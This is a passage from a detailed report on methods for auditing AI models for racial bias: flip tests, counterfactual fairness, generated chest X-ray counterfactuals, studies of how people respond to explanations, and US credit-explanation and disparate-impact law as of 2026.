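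It is also unclear whether OSCAR would detect a dependence of realistic strength. In the mildest imbalance tested on X-rays, 60% of women and 40% of men had fluid around the lungs, so the odds were 2.25 times as high for women. At that level, the partial correlation had moved toward zero with ResNet50 and slightly below zero with the second design. In the MIMIC-CXR sample described earlier, the odds of the same condition were about 1.9 times as high for white patients as for Black patients. An association of that size might not show up in OSCAR's results, either because networks make little use of it or because the method isn't sensitive enough.

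A high correlation would still leave some doubt, since two models can rely on the same regions for different reasons. Comparing the audited model with a baseline reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers treat the baseline only as an approximate reference that may also use shortcuts.

To run this comparison for race, an auditor needs race labels for the images, enough data to train a race classifier and a balanced baseline model, and heatmaps from the model under audit. The images must also be aligned, so that a given region shows the same thing in each. A patient or doctor looking at a single heatmap doesn't have these. Public brain MRI datasets often lack race labels, and balancing the data can mean discarding most of it. The Alzheimer's dataset had 658 white and 85 Black participants, so a baseline with equal numbers of each would use 170 of the 743.

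## Changing race and watching whether the decision changes

An auditor can change a person's race, run the model again and compare the outputs. This is more direct than using attributions and heatmaps to infer how the model would have treated the same person if their race had been different. It is hard to decide what else should change along with race. The auditor can edit one entry in a table, but the person's postcode, salary or X-ray may also depend on race, and nobody can observe what those would have been if the person's race had been different.

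### The flip test on a table

The simplest version, a flip test, changes only the race column. In the postcode example, the bank refuses everyone with z = 1, who make up 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. If an auditor flips the race entry for all 2,000 applicants, no decision changes. If the bank instead refuses everyone in group 1, all 2,000 decisions change. The test measures exactly whether each person's decision depends directly on race. It takes one extra run per person and needs no reference group or linear approximation. It correctly finds no direct dependence in the postcode model, but an auditor who stopped there would miss the 80-point gap in refusal rates between the groups.

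The auditor should compare scores as well as decisions. Suppose a model adds 5 points to every Black applicant's risk score and refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, changing each applicant's race shifts every score by 5 points but changes only about 5% of decisions.

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) ran a flip test on a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Changing only the race entry to white turned a predicted failure into a pass for 45 non-white students in the test data, while the opposite change did so for three white students. This is cleaner evidence than the DiCE results on census data, where race could change together with other inputs. But when they deleted race and retrained the model, the gap in favourable predictions fell only from 15.9 to 14.3 points, so most of it either had another source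 or came back through proxies for race.

A flip test can also miss a model's use of race, or something close to it, if a second column contains the same information. In data on young offenders in Catalonia, one column recorded whether a person was a foreigner and another recorded national group. Flipping the first column changed the result for 7 of the 28 foreigners who the model predicted would reoffend. Deleting that column reduced the gap between foreigners and locals from 17.5 to 11.9 points, and deleting national group as well reduced it to 1.0.

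### Changing what race would have changed too

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test that also changes whatever race affects. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person had belonged to a different group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other race a′. A is race, X is the other inputs, and U stands for unobserved background factors. The subscript A←a′ means that race is set to a′ and everything that depends on race is recalculated.

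The calculation requires a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, and equations for how strong those effects are. The auditor then follows three steps:

1. Estimate the person's background factors U from their actual race and other inputs.
2. Set race to the other value.
3. Recalculate the inputs from the new race and the same U, and run the model on them.

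One of the paper's examples concerns a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Drivers of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Let U be aggressiveness, let A be 1 for that race and 0 for others, and let the preference for red be X = A + U. A driver with A = 1 and U = 2 has X = 3. The table gives the risk score from two models.

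| Model | Actual driver | Only the race entry changed | Race and its effects changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only: X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Colour adjusted for race: X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

An auditor who relied on the flip test would approve the colour-only model, which is unfair because it charges this driver and others of the same race more for a preference that comes partly from race. The auditor would also reject the adjusted model, which is counterfactually fair because subtracting A leaves only aggressiveness.

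A model is counterfactually fair if it uses only inputs that race does not affect, but there may be few or none. Kusner and colleagues found none in a survey of 21,790 American law students, because they considered both grades and entrance test scores biased by race and sex. They therefore used stronger assumptions to build two models that predict first-year grades. One assumed that a hidden quantity, knowledge, affects every grade and score. The other used what remained of each student's grades and scores after subtracting the average effects of race and sex. Their typical prediction errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used race and sex and 0.894 for one that omitted them.

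The researchers used the knowledge model to simulate the same students with a different race. Predictions changed for the model that received race and, somewhat less, for the one that omitted it. These changes are evidence of unfairness only if the knowledge model is right, since it generated the simulated students.

Data cannot fully establish whether such a model is right. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 live in the penalized postcode, and that who lives there depends on a background number u, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Members of group 1 live there if u is below 0.6. For group 0, the rule could be "u below 0.4" or "u above 0.6", since both give the observed 40%. A refused member of group 1 must have u below 0.6. Had that person been in group 0, their chance of being refused would have been 67% (0.4/0.6) under the first rule and zero under the second. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge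 that even experiments on every variable would not generally show which of such rules is correct.

Some methods use matching instead of a causal graph. FlipTest, which Goethals and colleagues describe, pairs people in one group with people in the other to minimize the total distance between pairs, then compares the decisions within each pair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, match people with near neighbours and compare the attributions too. On credit, income and mortgage data, they found that attributions still differed between matched people even when models were trained to equalize outcomes. Matching can be run without causal assumptions, but it requires a measure of distance, and matched people may differ in ways unrelated to race.

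### Comparing the changes that would reverse a refusal

PreCoF, the main method that Goethals and colleagues propose, looks for proxies in a model that does not receive race. For each refused person, it changes one input at a time to a set of standard values and records whether the decision reverses. For input j,

CoF(j, group) = (refused members whom a change in j alone would get approved) / (all refused members)

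PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group)

Suppose the bank in the postcode example also refuses all low-income applicants, and 20% of people have low incomes whatever their race or postcode. It then refuses 920 of the 1,000 people in group 1 and 280 of the 1,000 in group 0.

| Change that would reverse the refusal | Group 1 | Group 0 | PreCoF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode alone | 720 (78%) | 80 (29%) | +50 points |
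| Income alone | 20 (2%) | 180 (64%) | −62 points |
| Only both together | 180 (20%) | 20 (7%) | – |

PreCoF correctly identifies postcode as the reason that affects group 1 more. But without the income rule, changing the postcode would reverse every refusal in both groups, so its score would be zero despite the 80-point gap. Because the method compares reasons only among people who were refused, it misses a proxy that accounts for all the refusals.

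In the law school data, the entrance test score was the only input that reversed unfavourable predictions more often for non-white than for white students. Removing both the score and race reduced the gap from 14.3 to 7.5 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The researchers leave it to policymakers to decide whether the score is a proxy for race or a legitimate reason.

Changing almost every other input reversed predictions more often for white students, because white students with unfavourable predictions tended to be closer to the threshold. In a COMPAS dataset, changing any input reversed predictions more often for white defendants, so PreCoF identified no proxy affecting African-American defendants. Reversing the prediction for a person far from the threshold may require changing several inputs at once, and PreCoF changes only one. The researchers suggest extending it to combinations.

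### Drawing the same image with a different race

An image has no race field to change, so researchers train a second network to generate an altered version of the image. The first studies used faces. Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, altered attributes of generated faces and checked whether a smile detector's output changed. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, varied signs of race and gender in small steps and measured how steeply the outputs of commercial classifiers rose or fell. Dash and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, added a causal graph so that changing one attribute could also change others.

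Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, extended the approach to chest X-rays and added a statistical test. Their method works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a list of numbers, called a code.
2. Another network shifts the code in whatever direction makes the patient's race hardest to predict from it.
3. A diffusion model, which builds images by gradually removing noise, redraws the X-ray from the shifted code and a race label. It makes an Asian, a Black and a white version.
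4. The auditor runs the disease classifier on all three versions.
5. A statistical test over many patients determines whether the outputs differ by more than chance.

The theory behind the test relies on the average, over patients and races, of

(output for this race − average output over all races)²

The squared measure is zero only if the classifier never responds to the race label. Without squaring, effects in opposite directions would cancel. Suppose one patient's white, Asian and Black versions receive disease probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and another's receive 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The average for each race is 0.45, but the squared measure is 0.02 for both patients.

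The printed formula for the test appears to contain an error. For a classifier that ignores race, one side of the formula would be three times the other, so the test would flag almost any such classifier. The reported false-alarm rates are much lower, so the researchers' code presumably calculates something other than the printed formula.

### What the error rates mean

Ma and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 classifiers trained on artificial data, for which they could calculate the true effect of the protected attribute. Each case in this data was a list of 32 numbers rather than an image. The method detected 96.1% of the biased classifiers but also wrongly flagged 22.0% of the fair ones. The team then tested 100 networks on each of two X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, covering five diagnoses.

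How likely a flagged model is to be biased depends on how common biased models are. If 100 of every 1,000 models are biased, the synthetic rates imply that the test flags 96 of those and 198 of the 900 fair ones, so only about a third of the flagged models are biased.

| Data | Biased models caught | Fair models flagged | Share of flagged models that are biased, if 10% of all models are | The same, if 50% are |
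|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 96.1% | 22.0% | 33% | 81% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% | 41% | 86% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% | 42% | 87% |

The method is better at ruling out strong dependence on race than at proving it. At the 10% rate, fewer than 1% of the models that pass are biased on each of the three datasets.

These figures depend on the threshold the researchers used to separate biased models from fair ones. They measured expected counterfactual accuracy, the share of cases in which the prediction for a given race equals the average prediction across races, and counted a model as fair if this share was at least 0.8. A "fair" model could therefore still respond to race in up to a fifth of cases, so some of the false alarms may be correct detections of weak dependence.

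The X-ray figures have a more serious weakness. Nobody knows the true effect of race in real X-rays, so the researchers calculated expected counterfactual accuracy from the same generator's codes. An error in the generator can therefore affect both the test and the standard for judging it. The false-alarm rates are also not very informative about fluid around the lungs, because no classifier scored in the higher range for that diagnosis.

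Among the simpler methods, tests based on demographic parity and equal opportunity often missed clearly biased models. Methods that used generated images without the second step, or that followed Dash and colleagues, caught more of these models but raised more false alarms than the full method.

### The classifier's habit or the generator's

If a diagnosis changes when the generator redraws an X-ray, the classifier may have responded to race or to something else the generator changed. Ma and colleagues checked for this in several ways. A separate network recognized the intended race in 89% to 94% of the redrawn images. Networks trained to tell redrawn images from real ones did little better than guessing when race had changed, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.58. Probes for race scored 0.79 to 0.89 on the original codes and 0.50 to 0.55 on the shifted ones.

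None of these checks measures whether the signs of disease survived, and there is reason to doubt that they fully did. In the MIMIC-CXR sample described earlier, fluid around the lungs was more common in white patients than in Black patients, so a code that recorded exactly who had fluid would carry some information about race. Removing all information about race from the code must therefore remove some information about fluid, and the generator may then add or remove fluid in the image according to the race label. If it does, even a classifier that ignores race would rightly change its diagnosis. The effect may be small, because fluid alone predicts whether a patient is white or Black with an AUC of only about 0.56, and the probes cannot rule out that the shifted code kept the information about fluid. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that changes resembling disease could make the test reject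 a fair model, and they advise having radiologists inspect the images.

One way to separate the two habits is to build classifiers whose bias is known. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) did this for the direction of the X-ray beam (the view), not for race. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, varying the association between fluid and view across ten levels from weak to very strong. They then redrew the test images with the opposite view.

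Changing the view altered 11% of the predictions at the lowest level and 47% at the highest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an ordinary accuracy check could easily have missed the problem. As a control, the researchers applied random flips, small shifts and colour changes to the original images, and the rate of altered predictions stayed flat across the ten levels.

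The rise is better evidence than any single rate, because a fault in the generator would probably affect all ten levels. The control is weaker because it never passed through the generator, so it cannot reveal the generator's side effects. The generator probably had some, since a separate classifier found that only 73% of images kept their original fluid label after a change of view, compared with 83% after a change of age, though some of those mismatches are the classifier's own errors. The 11% doesn't measure only false alarms either, because even at the lowest level fluid was present in 10% of images from one view and 18% from the other.

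Xing and colleagues also expanded the training data with images in which the view had been changed. In a separate set of runs, this cut the share of altered predictions from 59% to 12% at the highest level of bias. They used one version of their generator to make the training images and another to audit the classifiers, so that a classifier could not pass simply by learning the quirks of the generator used in the audit. Someone auditing for racial bias could likewise impose an association between race and disease at several strengths and check that the measured effect rises as the association gets stronger.

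Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, create counterfactuals without a generator, objecting that generated ones explain one opaque model with another. Their method starts with an image that the classifier considers healthy and finds the most similar image that the classifier considers diseased. It identifies a small set of pixels in the second image that is sufficient for the diagnosis, then shifts pixels in a small patch of the first image toward those values until the diagnosis changes. The best version succeeded on 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin images within fixed limits on how much the image could change.

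This method shows what would change a diagnosis, not what would happen if race changed, so it does not replace the generative method. It could still help with skin images because the user can choose which region to change. If small changes to the healthy skin around a lesion reversed the diagnosis, an auditor would have reason to suspect that the classifier relies on skin tone. The method is poorly suited to chest X-rays because the signs of race are spread over the whole image.

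### Whether race can be switched at all

Some philosophers and social scientists reject the idea of changing a person's race and keeping the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) set out the main argument in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, mostly using sex as the example. Applied to race, it goes as follows:

1. To say what would have happened to someone of another race, an analyst must be able to change race on its own and then work out the effects.
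2. A causal graph assumes that this is possible. It treats race as a trait inside the individual, with arrows to things like postcode and income, and assumes that altering one arrow would leave race and the other arrows as they were.
3. Race is a social status, however, and segregated housing, unequal schooling and the way others treat a group are part of what that status consists of. Owing rent is similarly part of being a tenant, and not a separate event that tenancy causes.
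4. Without those features, there is no race left to switch, so the graph separates things that cannot be separated.
5. The counterfactual therefore does not describe a coherent alternative, and its answer cannot establish whether a decision was discriminatory.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would instead identify what makes up a group's social status and ask whether a decision is acceptable given what that status means. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) make a related argument in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that a claim such as "she would have got the loan if she had been white" is true or false only relative to some theory of what race is, and that the theory needed may be incoherent. They recommend caution and set out principles for using counterfactuals, but do not reject every use.

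Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and in effect dispute the first premise. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For instance, researchers can randomize the names on job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives and nothing else about the applicant. This argument supports experiments on perceived race well, but it is less helpful for a causal graph with a single variable called race. Changing a name, a neighbourhood or a childhood can give different answers, so the analyst still has to say which change the variable represents.

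The third premise is also open to dispute. Housing segregation has changed over time, but people have kept recognizing the same racial groups, which suggests that segregation is at least partly an effect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that the meaning of belonging to those groups changed as well. Data cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which features define a race and which merely follow from it.

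Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that race can be separated from a person's other characteristics. Their objection matters little for a flip test, as long as the auditor takes the result to show only how the model responds to its race entry. It matters more for generated images. Ma and colleagues describe race as a social, political and legal construct and call their changes purely computational, but their method assumes that every X-ray comes from a race label and a set of other factors independent of it. If that assumption fails, the redrawn X-ray does not show how the patient would have looked with another race. If the diagnosis changes, the auditor can still report that it changes with the features this generator associates with the label "Black".

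## What people conclude when they are shown an explanation

An accurate explanation of a biased model helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it and act on it. Experiments have measured different outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people judge a model unfair, whether that judgement is correct, and whether their own decisions become fairer when they use the model's advice.

Suppose 100 loan officers see explanations from a biased model and another 100 see explanations from an unbiased one. If 80 officers in the first group and 70 in the second call their model unfair, the officers can barely tell the two models apart, and the first group's result alone would make the explanations seem more useful than they are. Several of the experiments below used only biased models, so they cannot measure how often people call an unbiased model unfair. An officer who correctly recognizes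 the bias may also go on approving exactly the people the model recommends.

### When the explanation names race

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of reoffending predictions based on the Broward County data. The model was a logistic regression with race among its five inputs. One version, trained on the raw data, counted being African American against a defendant. The researchers trained the other version on adjusted data, which removed most of that effect. Each participant saw one version, with one of four styles of explanation:

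- An influence explanation lists how strongly each input counts in the model.
- A demographic explanation gives the share of people in each category, such as each race, who had the predicted outcome in the training data.
- A sensitivity explanation lists the changes to the defendant's inputs that would reverse the prediction.
- A case-based explanation gives the share of people with identical inputs who had the predicted outcome.

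Participants rated six predictions from 1 to 7. In two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the raw-data model's prediction.

The ratings were partly correct. On average, participants rated the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one, and the two race-dependent predictions as less fair than the other four. They distinguished the race-dependent predictions better with sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern a single defendant, than with the two styles that describe the whole model. Sensitivity explanations showed the dependence on race most explicitly, because they stated that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

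Participants' existing beliefs also mattered. A third of them considered race a fair or neutral input, and they did not rate the raw-data model as less fair. The special advantage of sensitivity explanations for exposing race-dependent cases in the raw-data model became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for these beliefs (p = 0.03, compared with 0.66 before), so it needs replication. Every participant saw an explanation, so the study can compare explanation styles but cannot show that any of them is better than no explanation.

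The experiment also showed participants race-dependent predictions much more often than they occurred in the test data. Only 23 of about 1,000 test cases had such predictions, all of them close to the model's threshold. Someone shown six random cases would have about a one in eight chance of seeing any. In the other cases, a sensitivity explanation would not mention race, even though race had the same weight in the model every time.

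### When the bias comes through a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared direct and proxy bias using gender. Its 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers took real loan records and gave each applicant an invented gender, assigned so that women repaid late more often. One model received the applicant's gender, while the other received their university instead, with women's colleges serving as a proxy for gender.

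Each participant judged five women and five men after being shown the model's predictions. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so women's acceptance rate was two-thirds of men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed. The charts were based directly on the weights of a logistic regression, so any failure to notice the bias was not due to an inaccurate explanation.

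The table shows how the results differed between participants who saw the charts and those who did not. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Effect of the charts | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Participants who disagreed with the model because of unfairness | +33 points* | −3 points |
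| Acceptance rate for women | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Acceptance rate for men | −4 points | 0 points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |

The charts revealed direct bias but not proxy bias, and participants accepted fewer women in both cases. Many people who could see that the model used gender, and who called it unfair, evidently still followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalize a biased prediction. Accuracy rose by 4 points with the gender model and 2 with the university model, but this does little to offset the bias, because the data was invented so that treating women as worse risks improved accuracy. Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's in every condition.

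After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. About half of those using the university model also saw how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies. All of them then judged ten more applicants. These are the changes between the first ten and the second ten for the university model:

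| What the researchers disclosed | Charts shown | Fairness rating | Women's acceptance rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap only | No | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Gap and correlation | No | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Gap only | Yes | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Gap and correlation | Yes | −0.66* | +0.16* |

Disclosing the correlation made the clearest difference to whether people recognized the problem. Among participants shown charts, the share who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 22 percentage points when they were told about the correlation and by 3 when they were not. The additional improvement in decisions, from 0.10 to 0.16, could be due to chance.

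Most of that improvement also only offset the harm caused by the charts. Participants who had both charts and full disclosure accepted women at nearly the same relative rate as participants who had neither (a difference of 0.03, not significant). Because every group received some disclosure before the second ten, part of the change could be due to practice or to the questions about gender and fairness that everyone answered in between.

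### Why people miss a proxy

Readers can easily recognise gender or race in a chart, but they have to know who studies at a university to see that it may stand in for either. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, one participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not work out from the charts whether the model was discriminating. Interpreting a postcode requires similar knowledge of who lives there, which a loan officer in another city is unlikely to have. Even a local would struggle to recognise bias in a model that relies on ten weak proxies.

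People may also take the absence of a sensitive word as a sign that the model is fair. The charts for the university model provide little evidence of this, because they did not significantly raise fairness ratings, but a text experiment provides more. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) asked people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, with recommendations from one of two models. Both models gave the same recommendations, including the same mistakes, which followed gender stereotypes. LIME highlighted gendered words for one model and words relevant to the job for the other. A third group saw no highlighting.

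In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that when the highlighted words were gendered, participants rated the model as less fair and overrode it more often, by 4.5 percentage points. These overrides classified more women as professors, which reduced the gap in error rates between men and women. When the highlighted words looked relevant, participants reinforced the stereotypes and the gap grew. Neither kind of highlighting helped participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Overall accuracy did not change, and the gap shrank only because mistakes moved from one group to the other.

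Since the recommendations were identical, the difference between the two groups must come from the highlighting. The reaction to highlighting probably carries over to race, because a race column in an explanation is as conspicuous as a gendered word. The 4.5 points do not carry over, and neither does the ease of spotting the attribute, since a loan record may hint at race only through a postcode. Heatmaps do not name anything, and in the earlier study of 200 people they did not lead participants to reject a faulty image classifier.

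A blatantly biased recommendation can come with an explanation that mentions only legitimate reasons. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 people chose between pairs of job candidates. When a pair consisted of a man and a woman, an AI assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the assistant would have recommended the other candidate if that person's education score had been higher. This was false, because qualifications did not affect the recommendation in these pairs.

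Participants followed the assistant 70% of the time when the candidates had similar qualifications, and only 8 of the 294 reported the gender bias. More may have noticed it, since the question was optional and asked only whether anything about the tool had stood out. When participants later chose without the assistant, those who had seen no explanations tended to choose the gender it had favoured, while those who had seen explanations tended to choose the other gender. Awareness of the bias probably didn't cause that reversal, since so few people reported it.

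### Race in hiring and lending

Recognizing racial bias may not be enough to resist it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied people who screened résumés with racially biased AI recommendations, and found that the recommendations could sway people even if they considered them poor or unimportant. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without recommendations but followed severely biased ones about 90% of the time. The university takes the remaining 10% as a sign that people can recognize the bias but not fully counteract it, though some participants may simply have preferred another candidate.

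Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about status. The experiment was about biased recommendations rather than explanations, but it suggests that even an explanation that convinces people a model is biased may still leave much of the model's influence on their decisions intact.

People may also choose not to look at an explanation. Rand (2026), in *Employees aren't questioning AI advice enough*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI system considered one borrower riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many declined, most often when their bonuses depended on repayment. Experiments that show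 every participant an explanation therefore probably overstate its effect on lenders who have to choose to open it.

### A favourable result for race

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations made people's parole decisions fairer. The 48 participants, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to candidates based on the Broward County data. The researchers assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white candidates, so race carried no information about reoffending.

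Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias, in an order that varied between people. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed and how much each input contributed. It was closer to the disclosures in the loan experiment than to an ordinary attribution, because it showed users explicitly that the model was biased. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts, and balanced the recommendations across races.

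Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 27 points without the AI to 11 points with the charts. Several other racial gaps also narrowed.

The number of decisions could explain this. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and chance alone produces larger gaps in small samples. With four candidates of each race, someone who gets three right in one group and two in the other has a gap of 25 points. The last column below gives the average gap for someone with a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, regardless of the candidate's race.

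| Condition | Decisions | Reported gap in accuracy | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues say they found no significant effect of the differing numbers in a simulation they ran before the study. However, the reported gaps are no larger than a person with no racial bias would show, so the decline is not good evidence that the charts helped.

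The share of parole denials that were correct reportedly rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% figure is odd because half of the candidates reoffended and 60% of decisions were right, so more than 55% of all denials must have been correct. The average may have included zeros for people who denied parole to nobody, which would happen more often with 8 decisions than with 32.

The loan experiment is firmer evidence that explanations can help, because participants accepted more women when they had charts and disclosure than they had with charts alone. The researchers had told them the fact about the model that they could not get from the charts.

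### What a refused applicant can learn

In the earlier example, a bank refuses everyone from one postcode and everyone with a low income. The bank could give a refused member of group 1 an accurate explanation that the postcode alone was decisive. A bank in a city where both groups were spread evenly across postcodes would give the same explanation, so the applicant could not tell from it whether the rule affected one group more.

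A table of refusal rates, 92% for group 1 and 28% for group 0, would show the difference immediately, but not whether postcode or income had decided the applicant's request. To connect the explanation to the gap, the applicant would also need to know that most of group 1 lives in the postcode and most of group 0 does not. The correlation that Goyal and colleagues disclosed is the same type of information.

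When a decision depends directly on race, an explanation can be better evidence than a table of approval rates. The race rule described at the start approves half of each group, so the table would show no disparity. One accurate explanation that listed race as a factor would establish that the decision depended on it.

People without technical training can often read a table of group outcomes. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with four fairness measures for a system that suggests job vacancies. Participants chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and tried to name the group that fared worst. Of the 70, 42 were right, 14 named the attribute instead of the group, and 14 gave wrong or vague answers.

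Success depended on how long people spent, not on how well they understood the measures. Their median score on the measures after the task was only 43%. The result is not a direct comparison with explanations, because the dashboard highlighted badly affected groups and the invented data did not include race. Still, finding the worst-off group required much less outside knowledge than recognizing a women's college as a proxy.

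A gap would not prove the applicant's case either, because differences in outcomes may arise from legitimate differences between groups, as *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) points out. The applicant also needs the bank, or someone else who can see many decisions and the race of each person concerned, to compile the table.

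## What audits and the law ask of explanations

United States law entitles a refused borrower to the lender's reasons, and European law entitles people to an explanation of many automated decisions. Neither entitles the individual to see outcomes by race. A lender can therefore meet its duty to explain with an accurate answer that doesn't reveal a proxy for race.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

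The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress extended to race in 1976, forbids discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through rules called Regulation B. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

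The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of these rules, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness. But it need not explain "how or why" a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

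A bank that refuses everyone from one postcode could give a complete and truthful notice by listing "postcode" as the reason. The applicant would still not learn that the rule mainly affects Black applicants. A notice that lists four reasons can also leave out weak proxies for race, as a short LIME explanation can.

The lender also has some choice in how to select the reasons. The CFPB accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and the reasons are the factors on which the refused person falls furthest below the average. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 150 points and an applicant scores 95:

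| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 10 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 3 |
| Income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 33 | 13 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 25 | 10 | 27 | 12 |
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| Number of accounts | 20 | 26 | 6 | 27 | 7 |

One method ranks postcode first among the four reasons, while the second leaves it out because most applicants live in low-scoring postcodes, which makes this applicant's postcode look ordinary. For a scorecard that adds up points, the second method gives the same values as interventional SHAP with all applicants as the reference group, but with the opposite sign.

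In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that the duty to give reasons still applied to lenders who use complex algorithms, as Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* recounts. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular, and a later one on the sample forms for notices, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty has not changed, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

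### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

An applicant who discovered the proxy would still need a law against using it. Regulation B used to recognize disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means that had less disparate impact.

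The CFPB removed this test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it is a proxy designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders or enforcing the law. An April 2025 executive order had made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".

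The CFPB argues that the wording of the credit statute does not support disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB finds no comparable words in the credit statute. Opponents cite a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. They also point out that regulators read the statute that way for decades. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the statute and two others have assumed without deciding that they are possible, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

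Opponents also argued that intent is especially hard to establish when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that intentional proxies remain illegal and that liability for effects could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. This reply does not address proxies that nobody chose. In the earlier example of induced discrimination, the model gave weight to postcode only because the developer had deleted race, perhaps with good intentions. An explanation could correctly show that the model relied on postcode without providing any evidence of intent.

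The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued over the rule in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July. The parties will file arguments until January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal.

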